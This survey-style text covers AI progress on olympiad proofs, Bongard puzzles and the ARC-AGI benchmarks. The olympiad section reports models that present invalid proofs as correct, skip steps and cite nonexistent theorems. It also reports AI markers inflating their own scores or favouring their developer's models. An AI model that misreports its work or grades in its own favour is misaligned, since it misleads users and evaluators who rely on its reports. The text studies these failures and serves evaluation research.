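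Two mathematicians with IMO gold medals, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Four complete solutions earned 28 points, one short of gold. Partial progress on another problem could have earned the missing point. Of the 609 contestants, 58 won gold.

But students had nine hours in total. On the hardware Google used, the same time limit would have left only the geometry problem, worth 7 points. The silver-medal score was therefore good evidence that a machine could find such proofs, but not that it could compete under the students' conditions. One of the proofs was still remarkable, because only five contestants had solved that problem, Problem 6. (It would not have counted for Christiano's 4% forecast. To avoid problems that might suit machines,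 his rule named Problem 3 as the hardest whenever Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, as they were in 2024.)

### How a right answer can hide a bad proof

The other approach to olympiad mathematics is to have a language model read the problem and write a proof in ordinary language. This needs no translation into Lean, but a computer can't check the proof with certainty.

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes out a long line of reasoning, a program compares its final answer with the key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. By early 2025 this had produced models that did very well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. But this training rewards a faulty argument that reaches the right answer as much as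 a sound one.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models could write proofs. They used the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO, and began testing within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven.

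The table shows seven of the eleven models, with scores averaged over the four attempts. The last column gives the totals when the AI model o3-mini marked the answers using the marking scheme and a correct solution.

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) | Total when o3-mini marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
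| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The best model got 30% of the points, and seven of the eleven got less than 5%. Nearly all the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Of the top four models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was released before the problems were, so the other three could conceivably have trained on published solutions, though if they did, it didn't help them much.

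Problem 5 illustrates what an answer-only test would have missed. It asks for every positive whole number k such that

(1 / (n + 1)) × [C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ]

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1) / 3, which is a whole number only if k is even. With k = 4, the next two values of n give 41 and 362, both whole numbers. Anyone who tries a few cases like these can guess that the answer is all even numbers, which is correct. But the main difficulty is to prove that every even k works for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

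Petrov and colleagues found that models often treated a pattern in a few small cases as a proof. The models also called crucial steps trivial and skipped them. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have succeeded.

On Problem 5, QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues suspect that training on problems with a single final answer led it to look for one even when the question didn't call for it.

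The danger is smaller on easier contests. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human marks, graders accepted between 92.6% and 100% of the proofs from four contests that normally mark only the answer, but 35.1% of the USAMO proofs in the collection's main set. A correct answer to a routine problem probably comes with sound reasoning, but a correct answer is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the proof is harder to find than the answer.

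AI marking didn't solve the problem either. As the table shows, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9. It also ranked QwQ first, which the human judges had placed near the bottom. o4-mini was a better marker but favoured models made by OpenAI, its own developer. At that stage, a benchmark of proofs in ordinary language needed human markers, which made it expensive to run on many problems.

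### Gold at the 2025 olympiad

Four months after the USAMO, AI systems did far better at the IMO. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said OpenAI tested an experimental language model under the students' time limit, with the official problem statements and without tools or internet access. Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google's result. IT-Online reports that IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs by the criteria they use for students. Both systems solved Problems 1 to 5 completely and missed Problem 6.

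Google's Gemini Deep Think explored several lines of reasoning at once, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that the system had also trained on a collection of mathematical solutions and received general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI said that its model was not built for the IMO and used only general-purpose methods. If so, OpenAI's result is better evidence of general reasoning ability, though the company did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how much olympiad practice the model had.

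Formal methods reached the same level. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to plan proofs in ordinary language, breaks them into smaller claims, and searches for proofs of those claims in Lean, which keeps the certainty of formal proof. A separate program handles geometry. This system, too, solved the first five problems.

In Problem 6, Matilda has a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares and wants to place as few non-overlapping rectangular tiles as possible so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The obvious plan, leaving the diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048 tiles. On a 4 by 4 grid, the same plan takes six tiles, but five are enough if four 1 by 2 tiles surround a central 2 by 2 tile like the blades of a pinwheel. A larger version of this arrangement needs only 2,112 tiles on Matilda's grid. The contestant must also prove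 that no arrangement can use fewer.

All five problems outside geometry asked for an answer as well as a proof (Myers, 2025, *IMO 2025 problem statements*). Neither system found the number required in Problem 6, so both failed it even by the easier standard of answer-only tests.

### Did the gold medal show anything new?

The research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the IMO result showed very little. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. His scale runs from 5 to 50 in steps of five and measures how hard a problem is for olympiad contestants.

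| Problem | Subject | Difficulty rating | Solved by Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

The IMO usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, which was exceptionally hard. The other five were rated 25 or below for difficulty, and only one other IMO since 2000 had that many problems rated so low. An AI that could solve problems rated 30 but not 40 would have got the same score as one that could solve problems rated 45 but not 50.

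AI had also solved harder problems before. In May 2025 Google reported that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. After the 2025 IMO, the testing site MathArena tried models that were already public. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 in one of four tries and got substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. For each try, the model generated 32 solutions and chose one. Epoch AI concluded that the gold-medal systems differed mainly in being more reliable, since they had only one submission and all five proofs were complete.

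The argument is right about the upper limit of the systems' ability, because the contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50 and so could not show where in that range the systems would start to fail. But the claim that the result taught researchers little overall is less convincing.

Greater reliability was itself a large advance. If success on one problem doesn't affect the chance of success on another, a system with a 50% chance of solving each of the five problems would solve all five on a single try about 3% of the time. With a 90% chance on each, it would do so about 59% of the time. Reliability matters to anyone who wants to use a proof without checking it line by line, and only a few months earlier the models tested in *Proof or Bluff?* had regularly presented invalid proofs as correct.

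The comparison with AlphaProof also leaves out how much help and time each system had. AlphaProof faced a harder problem in 2024, but people translated the problems for it and it had up to three days. The 2025 systems read the official statements and finished within the students' time limit.

Difficulty ratings for people are also an imperfect guide to what is hard for machines. Problem 1 had the lowest rating of the six, yet none of the public models that MathArena tested solved it, while one of them solved Problem 3, rated 25. A person can see almost at once that removing a line along one side of the triangle in Problem 1 leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, but the gold-medal systems took paragraphs of algebra to establish this. Epoch AI thinks these systems just needed more time to find a way around their weak spatial intuition.

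To gather more evidence about harder problems, Epoch AI later rated problems from the AIME, USAMO and IMO on a common difficulty scale. The five solved IMO problems rate 7 or 8, and Problem 6 rates 9. Public models got more than 95% on problems rated up to 5. Epoch AI then gave the public version of Deep Think ten tries at each of two problems from the 2024 IMO, one rated 8 and one rated 9. The model failed every time. A model with a 26% chance of success on each try would fail ten times in a row only about 5% of the time, so this version's chance was probably lower than that on both problems. But this version was also weaker than the gold-medal version, scoring 61% instead of 83% on the 2025 IMO.

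Epoch AI had results for only three problems rated 9, and no language model had solved any of them. A model that could solve half of all such problems would still miss all three one time in eight, so the results were weak evidence of a barrier at that level. A year later, AI systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 IMO.

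## 2020 to 2026: Bongard problems given to neural networks and vision-language models

In 2025, the year AI systems earned gold at the olympiad, the best published score by an AI model on Bongard's hundred picture puzzles was 43. The average human participant in the same study solved about 47, and the best solved 68. Other researchers had spent the previous five years adapting the puzzles for machine learning. Models beat the human score on one new version, but many did no better than chance on another.

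### From stating a rule to sorting a picture

A neural network needs thousands of examples to learn from, and people draw Bongard problems slowly. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) counts only 394 hand-drawn puzzles, including Bongard's own. Answers written as sentences are also awkward to mark. Bongard-LOGO (2020) dealt with both difficulties. It contains 12,000 program-generated puzzles made of simple drawn shapes. As *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) explains, it also turned the task into a choice between two classes. The solver studies the pictures on each side and decides where a new one belongs.

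Later datasets replaced the drawings with photographs or realistic generated pictures.

| Dataset | Year | Pictures | Puzzles | Example of a rule (left against right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-LOGO | 2020 | Computer-drawn shapes | 12,000 | Same shapes against different shapes |
| Bongard-HOI | 2022 | Photographs | 53,000 | A person driving a car, or not |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | 2024 | Photographs | 1,010 | The top of a snow-covered mountain, or not |
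| Bongard-RWR | 2025 | Photographs | 60 | Arrows pointing different ways against the same way |
| Bongard-RWR+ | 2025 | AI-generated, realistic | 5,400 | As in Bongard-RWR |

A computer can mark a sorting test instantly, but a model that guesses will be right half the time. A model that knew the answer for 30% of the pictures and guessed the rest would score 65% on average. A model can also sort correctly without finding the rule, as the decision tree did with Bongard's nesting puzzle.

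Pawlonka and colleagues built a sorter of this kind. It converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. It finds the picture on each side that is least like the new one, then puts the new picture on the side where this worst match is closer. On Bongard-RWR+ it scored 52%, while four open vision-language models, which anyone can download, scored between 48% and 50%. The lead is tiny, but the program never forms a rule, so a model could also do slightly better than chance without forming one.

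Another way to avoid grading written answers is to have the model choose from a list of rules. The best open model, InternVL2.5, picked the right rule 91% of the time from a list of two and 57% of the time from a list of sixteen, where guessing would give about 6%, but it scored only 50% at sorting new pictures. The wrong options came from other puzzles, so a model could often eliminate them on superficial grounds, such as when a rule mentioned arrows and none of the pictures contained one. To sort a new picture, the model has to work out the rule and apply it.

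### Passing the human score on photographs

In one Bongard-OpenWorld puzzle, the photographs on one side all show a group at a wedding reception. *Cognitive Paradigms for Evaluating VLMs on Visual Reasoning Task* (Vaishnav and Tammet, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 on 500 of the dataset's puzzles, using three procedures. When the models saw all the photographs at once, GPT-4o sorted 80.0% of the new photographs correctly and Gemini 82.2%. When they had to write down a rule before seeing the new photograph, they scored 88.0% and 86.8%. When they described each photograph separately and then worked only from the descriptions, they scored 92.8% and 93.6%, above the human score of 91%.

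These leads are small. With 500 puzzles, each model's score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance could easily explain GPT-4o's lead of 1.8 points. The human score came from the dataset's creators, who may have used a different selection of puzzles. Choosing the best of three procedures on the same 500 puzzles also slightly inflates the models' scores. The safer conclusion is that the two models roughly matched people at this task.

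The success of separate descriptions is surprising, because Linhares argued that nobody can decide how to describe one picture without comparing it with the others. But the instructions asked for the objects, activities, setting and mood of each photograph. A description of those things will almost certainly include something used by a rule about wedding receptions, but probably not which side of a narrow neck two dots lie on.

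### Bongard's rules in realistic pictures

Bongard-RWR tests whether a model can recognise Bongard's abstract rules in photographs. It has only 60 puzzles, all made by hand, which is too few to compare models precisely. To make Bongard-RWR+, Pawlonka and colleagues had one AI model describe each photograph, generated 15 variations of each description, and had another model draw a picture from each variation. Two experts then checked whether each picture showed the intended idea. They initially agreed on 77.3% of the pictures, resolved what disagreements they could through discussion, and discarded about 30% of all the pictures.

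Skipping that check would have led the team to underestimate the models. In a version with two pictures per side, they replaced one approved picture on each side with a rejected one, and InternVL2.5's accuracy at choosing the rule fell by an average of 8.6 points.

Pawlonka and colleagues also ran a limited test of three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which all beat the open models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 65% at sorting new pictures, 70% at sorting from written descriptions, and 82% at choosing the rule from sixteen options. The older Gemini 2.0 had sorted 93.6% of the OpenWorld photographs, so the kind of rule makes a great difference even when all the pictures look realistic.

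Training on this kind of puzzle did not help much either. Three small networks that the team trained on up to 51,840 puzzles scored between 47% and 51% at sorting new ones.

The 5,400 puzzles provide less evidence than 5,400 independent puzzles would, because they come from only 54 of the handmade ones. For each of these, the team made ten left sides and ten right sides and combined them in all 100 ways, so a model that misunderstands one rule may get 100 puzzles wrong.

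Realistic pictures can also make an easy rule hard. The rule in Bongard's problem 3 is outline versus solid shapes. With his original drawings, 19 of 20 people found the rule, and InternVL2.5 found it in two of three attempts. With realistic pictures, InternVL2.5 chose the rule from a list of four only 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The low score may be partly due to the puzzle, because what counts as an outline is much less clear in a photograph than in a line drawing.

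### Eight models and twenty people on the original hundred

Wüst and colleagues returned to Bongard's drawings and his original task of stating the rule. They gave each model an image of all twelve pictures and told it to describe them, reason step by step and give one rule for each side. GPT-4o graded the answers by comparing them with Bongard's rules. Two human experts also marked 696 answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them 91% of the time. Errors at that rate could move a score of 43 by several points in either direction. GPT-4o was also given only one correct answer per puzzle, so it may have rejected other rules that worked.

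The table shows the average number of puzzles solved over three attempts, first when the model stated the rule in its own words and then when it chose from lists of rules.

| Model | Own words | 100 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| InternVL2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen2-VL | 14 | 11 | 66 |
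| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 |

OpenAI's o1 solved more puzzles than any earlier program, without being given a special vocabulary of shapes and relations. Providing the full list of rules helped o1 but made little difference to several other models. Cutting the list to ten helped every model a great deal. With ten options, o1 scored 91. It would have scored about 61 if it had recognised the rule in 57 puzzles and guessed in the other 43, so it must have been able to eliminate many wrong rules in puzzles it couldn't otherwise solve. Wüst and colleagues do not treat this as proof that o1 understood the rules.

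The gap between people and models was largest for spatial rules, which depend on where things are. Every model solved fewer than 25% of these puzzles, while the best participants solved more than 60%. Eighteen of the twenty people found the rule in problem 8, which is right versus left, but no model found it in any attempt. The models wrote about distorted shapes, symmetry and curved lines instead.

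Of the puzzles whose rules involve a particular concept, such as convexity, o1 solved about 77%, compared with 54% for the average participant. Nobody in the human group solved problem 4, which contrasts convex and concave shapes, but o1 solved it in two of three attempts. Wüst and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have known such geometrical ideas, while models were trained on text about them.

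People and models solved quite different puzzles. The model o1 did not solve 31 puzzles that more than half the participants solved, and it solved 16 that most participants did not. For this comparison, o1 had to succeed in at least two of three attempts. Together, the eight models solved 66 of the puzzles at least once, while the twenty people solved nearly all the puzzles.

The paper's abstract gives simple spirals as an example of what may seem trivial to people but models fail on. In problem 16, the spirals turn clockwise on one side and counterclockwise on the other. Only 5 of the 20 participants solved it. Most people can tell which way a spiral turns if asked, but in a Bongard problem they first have to notice that the direction matters.

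### Why did the average person solve fewer than half?

An average of 47 out of 99 is low for puzzles that supposedly need no special education, possibly because the participants were in a hurry. Each session had 33 puzzles and took roughly half an hour, or about 55 seconds per puzzle. Participants could skip a puzzle by clicking "I don't know", which they did after an average of 49 seconds. They could earn bonuses for correct answers, but may still have preferred to finish quickly.

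University students in an earlier study by Depeweg and colleagues did much better than the online participants tested by Wüst and colleagues. The students worked in a laboratory and couldn't skip a puzzle until two minutes had passed. The two studies can be compared on 49 puzzles. The five students who worked on all the puzzles solved an average of 42 of these 49, and the weakest of the five solved 40. Wüst and colleagues report an average of 20 for their online participants, although their results for individual puzzles add up to about 25. The best online participant solved 31.

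This suggests that a student who keeps trying can solve most of the 49 puzzles. It doesn't show how much of the difference was due to time, because the students also differed from the online group in education and probably in motivation. The sample of five people was very small.

The marking may also have affected the scores. Only 6 of the 20 online participants solved problem 100, the letter puzzle that Foundalis's students had found very easy, though they can hardly have needed more time to recognise a letter. Participants had to state a rule for both sides, and a strict judge could have rejected an answer that named one letter correctly but described the other loosely. Some participants may also have been tired or careless, since it was the last puzzle of the last session.

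But some of the puzzles are hard. Only 1 participant in 20 solved problem 54, and only 2 solved problem 58, which asks whether the solid squares in a picture are all the same size. The average of 47 therefore probably reflects both haste and a minority of very hard puzzles. A model that scores 50 has done better than a typical online volunteer with about a minute per puzzle, but patient students would probably do much better.

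### Checking a rule with a program

Langenfeld and colleagues tried to improve the models' scores by having them check the rules they propose with code. For each puzzle, a model proposes twelve rules, then writes short Python programs that measure a picture and assign it to one side.

Problem 11 contrasts elongated shapes with compact ones. A program can measure how close a shape is to a circle, but the model can't easily set the exact value that separates the two groups. It gives a plausible range, and a search routine tries 15 values, using the results so far to choose the next. The system keeps the value that sorts the example pictures best. If no program sorts at least 90% of the examples correctly, the model goes back to judging the pictures by reasoning in words. The system scores each proposed rule in this way and gives the highest-scoring one as its answer.

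With this system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 51 of the 99 puzzles, up from 44 without it, and GPT-4o solved 31, up from 24. Claude therefore went from just below the average of 47 in Wüst and colleagues' human study to just above it.

That comparison somewhat favors the model. It proposed six of its twelve rules after seeing the answers to the three preceding puzzles, and the other six after seeing the answers to three random ones. Bongard arranged his puzzles so that later ones build on earlier ones. Problems 18, 19 and 20 all involve a narrow neck, for example, so the answer to problem 18 is a strong hint for the next two. The human participants also saw the puzzles in order, but they had to find the earlier rules themselves.

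The hints and the twelve proposals may also account for some of the seven extra puzzles that each model solved. In a separate test that better isolates the effect of the programs, Langenfeld and colleagues gave the models the correct rule and some examples, and asked them to sort other pictures. Claude got 83.5% right by reasoning in words, 82.1% with programs alone, and 86.5% with both. The combination raised its score from 74.4% to 81.5% on spatial rules, but by only 1.5 points on rules about concepts. Programs seem to help most where the answer depends on exact measurement.

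Bongard's puzzles and their answers have been on the web for years, so the models may have memorised some of them. To test this, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides and repeated the sorting test. A model that had memorised which pictures belong on which side should have done worse. The scores barely changed. GPT-4o went from 77.5% to 77.1%, and Claude scored 83.8% after the swap.

This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the arrangement of the pictures, but much weaker evidence that they solved the 44 and 51 puzzles without remembering the rules. In the sorting test the model already has the rule, so remembering it from a website would not help, before or after the swap. It would help a great deal when the model has to state the rule itself. New, unpublished puzzles would be a better check.

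Both studies used models that are now old. The version of o1 dates from December 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Nobody appears to have published scores on Bongard's hundred problems for the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown how many of them current AI can solve.

### Do the models fail to see or fail to reason?

A model might fail a Bongard problem because it misperceives the pictures or because it can't work out what they have in common. Wüst and colleagues tried to separate these causes. In one test they told the models each puzzle's two rules and asked which rule applied to each picture. A model passed a puzzle only if it placed all twelve pictures correctly in at least two of three attempts, though o1 was given only one attempt. Gemini 2.0 did best, passing 30 of the 100 puzzles.

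Part of this low score is due to the strict pass mark. A model that places each picture correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all twelve right only about 28% of the time. But the individual mistakes suggest poor perception. Claude and GPT-4o called almost every spiral clockwise. In problem 55, the question is whether a small circle lies to the left or right of a hollow in a larger shape, as seen from inside the shape. The models tended to answer according to whether the circle was on the left or right of the whole picture, which is easier to see but irrelevant.

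In another test, the models had to suggest 20 possible rules for each puzzle, and they passed if Bongard's rule was among them. When limited to a single answer, o1 had solved 44 puzzles and LLaVA-OneVision 5, but with 20 suggestions they passed 72 and 32. Models can evidently produce the right rule more often than they can select it, but the cause is unclear. Selecting a rule requires checking the candidates against the pictures, so a model that perceives the pictures poorly will choose badly. Some passes may also be due to chance, because 20 guesses will include some of the rules that Bongard used often, such as large against small, even if the model has extracted little from the puzzle.

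Of the 44 puzzles that o1 solved, it passed all three tests on only 14. For many of the others, it stated the right rule but then misplaced pictures when told that rule. Wüst and colleagues suspect that the model infers a likely rule from the set as a whole without applying it to each picture. It could also have remembered some of the rules from its training data. Either would make the 43 a poor measure of how well o1 sees and reasons about individual drawings.

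Other failures are harder to attribute to perception. In problem 37, the triangle-and-circle puzzle with the irrelevant squares, some models placed all twelve pictures correctly when given the rule. Wüst and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is probably finding the pattern. People may also find this difficult, since few of Foundalis's students solved that puzzle. In problem 75, the triangle lies on the hollow side of an arc. Langenfeld and colleagues report that models did well on earlier puzzles about triangles and about hollow shapes, but their system never proposed a rule that combined the two.

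The photographs give similar evidence. The open model Pixtral sorted only 53.8% of the OpenWorld pictures correctly when it worked from its own descriptions, but 83.8% when Vaishnav and Tammet gave it rules that GPT-4o had written. Pixtral could evidently see enough in a photograph to apply a rule but could not find the rule itself.

OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, a more recent model, has the same difficulty on a newer benchmark. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents 108,797 generated puzzles in Bongard's format, with rules such as "more outlined objects than filled ones". Some test puzzles use rules from the training set, and others combine two rules in a new way. Without special training for the task, GPT-6-Sol chose the correct rule from a list for 69% of the puzzles with single or familiar rules and 84% of those with new combinations, but it could state the rule in its own words for only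 21% and 5%, respectively.

GPT-6-Sol did much better at turning rules into pictures. Given a rule and instructions for a drawing program, it wrote code that produced suitable scenes about 85% of the time for familiar rules and 83% for new combinations. So it can usually work with such a rule when told what it is, and the hard part is extracting the rule from the pictures.

The 5% may be too low. A small AI model, Qwen3.5-2B, marked the explanations and agreed with people on 94% of a sample of 400. But when nearly all the answers are wrong, a judge that rejected everything would also agree with people most of the time. The 94% is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the few good explanations. The puzzles are also not Bongard's, so these scores can't be compared with the 43 or the 51.

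*RuleForge* also shows how much training on a benchmark can raise a model's score. After such training, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B could state 38% of the familiar rules, compared with 21% for GPT-6-Sol, but only 2% of the new combinations. A test with only familiar rules would have greatly overstated the small model's ability to discover rules.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in *GEB-BENCH*, without using Bongard problems. They created pictures and stories that share a pattern, such as recursion or tiling (one unit repeated to fill a space). Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly identified a picture's pattern from four options 87.6% of the time. It scored 66.2% when choosing which of four stories followed the same pattern as the picture.

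Some of this drop could come from misreading the stories, so Zhang and colleagues looked at questions where a model had correctly identified the pattern in the picture and in each story separately. The models still made many matching errors. In one case, Gemini recognised tiling in a picture of identical cubbyholes and in a story that kept reusing the same sentence form. When asked which story matched the picture, it chose one in which two speakers took turns, although it had labelled that pattern correctly too.

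For Bongard's own puzzles, the evidence suggests that poor perception is a major cause of failure on spatial rules, and that many of the other failures come from difficulty in finding or combining ideas. A direct test would give the same model each puzzle twice, once as pictures and once as a list of exact coordinates for every line and curve. If the model solved only the coordinate version, the failure on the pictures would be due to perception. Coordinates would also avoid the weakness of the hand-translated puzzles that RF4 solved in 1993, because the model would still have to decide whether three touching lines count as a triangle.

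## 2019 to 2026: ARC-AGI and what a passing score shows

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI as a benchmark from the start, whereas Bongard's puzzles became one only when other people adopted them. ARC-AGI's three versions are the most sustained attempt so far to build a test that is easy for people and hard for AI. AI took about five years to beat the average person on the first version and a little over five months on the third.

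### Grids, harder grids and games

In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows an input and the output that a hidden rule makes from it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one public task, green lines run across a black background and some form closed loops. The output is the same picture with the inside of every loop filled in yellow.

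Each task resembles a Bongard problem, because the solver must infer a rule from a few pictures. But the answer is a grid instead of a sentence, so a computer can mark it by comparing cells. The grids are at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours, and the tasks rely only on ideas that Chollet thinks all people share, such as objects, symmetry, and inside versus outside.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but used more complicated rules. In one task, a key at the top of the grid shows shapes with different numbers of holes, each in its own colour. The solver has to give each grey shape below the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes. ARC Prize (2025) found that AI systems checked for symmetry or mirroring in such tasks but did not treat the shapes in the key as symbols. Other tasks combine several rules, or apply a rule differently depending on the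 context.

The designers of ARC-AGI-2 dropped every task that programs had solved in a 2020 contest and wrote new ones around the weaknesses of current reasoning models. This mildly selected against models, which partly explains their very low scores at launch. The new tasks were also harder for people. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a person takes about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

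ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games in March 2026. The player sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. One game, tu93, starts as a maze. Later levels add guards to fight and then moving patrols, so the player has to keep revising their idea of how the game works. Of the 13 people who tried tu93, 9 finished all nine levels.

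The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were really different, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also ran players that pressed buttons at random, and aimed for levels that such a player would beat less than once in 10,000 tries. (They made an exception for the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial.)

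### From five years to five months

The first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, much as Maksimov's Bongard solver had done in the 1970s. Similar programs had the top scores for three more years. Making language models larger raised their scores little. GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, scored only 10.3%.

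Two changes in 2024 ended this long plateau. One was test-time training, in which a program adjusts a model using a puzzle's own examples before the model answers. This raised the best contest score to 53.5%. The other was new models that reason at length before they reply. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at about $200 per task. The average person in ARC Prize's comparison scored 64.2%.

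The same system scored only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, by ARC Prize's estimate, while the average person scored 60%. In November 2025 the best contest entry reached 24%, at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The leading companies' models, which don't have to run within the contest's small budget, improved faster. By March 2026 The Decoder described the first two versions of ARC-AGI as effectively saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

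The contest entries caught up within weeks. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. These systems run offline on limited hardware, so nobody had to send the private tasks to a company's servers. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

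| Version | Launch | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 75.7% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 4% (March 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) |

A high score on one version of ARC-AGI was a poor guide to performance on the next, even though all three versions were meant to test much the same ability. A system that beat the average person on ARC-AGI-1 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2, a harder test in the same format, and models that did very well on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, however, and the scores measure different things.

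Preparation may explain some of this. The ARC-AGI-1 and 2 tasks are easy to imitate, and a computer can check the answers, so a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* states that ARC Prize believes this happened, intentionally or not. The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt contained grids of digits and never mentioned ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's colour code.

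That is good evidence that Gemini's training data included a lot of ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show that the data included the private tasks, and ARC Prize publishes a training set for people to train on. It also doesn't show how much the training raised Gemini's score. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers responded by publishing only 25 games and keeping 110 private. The private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and work differently, so training on the public games should help less.

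### Did o3 find the intended rules?

Marking only the finished grid is easy and objective, but it doesn't show how the solver found the answer. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 tasks in the ARC format, each built around a simple concept such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked models for both the output grid and the rule in words, then classed each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the concept) or wrong.

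OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the grids right when it read them as text, with a digit for each colour. People, who saw the coloured grids, got 73%. But the rules the models gave relied on superficial shortcuts much more often than people's did, so Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text can overstate a model's grasp of the concepts.

Suppose the intended rule is "keep the shape on top", and in every example the top shape happens to be red, which the text encodes as 2, while the others are blue, encoded as 1. A model could produce a perfect grid by using the shortcut "keep the shape with the largest digit". The shortcut would fail if the two colours were swapped.

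With the grids presented as images, o3's accuracy fell to 6%. Here the written rules suggested the opposite error, that accuracy can understate how well a model has understood the concept. Models often stated the intended rule but couldn't carry it out, perhaps because they misjudged the size of the grid or put a shape one column too far to the left. Such slips count as failures because a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

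Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies here, and asking for the rule gives researchers a second piece of evidence about competence.

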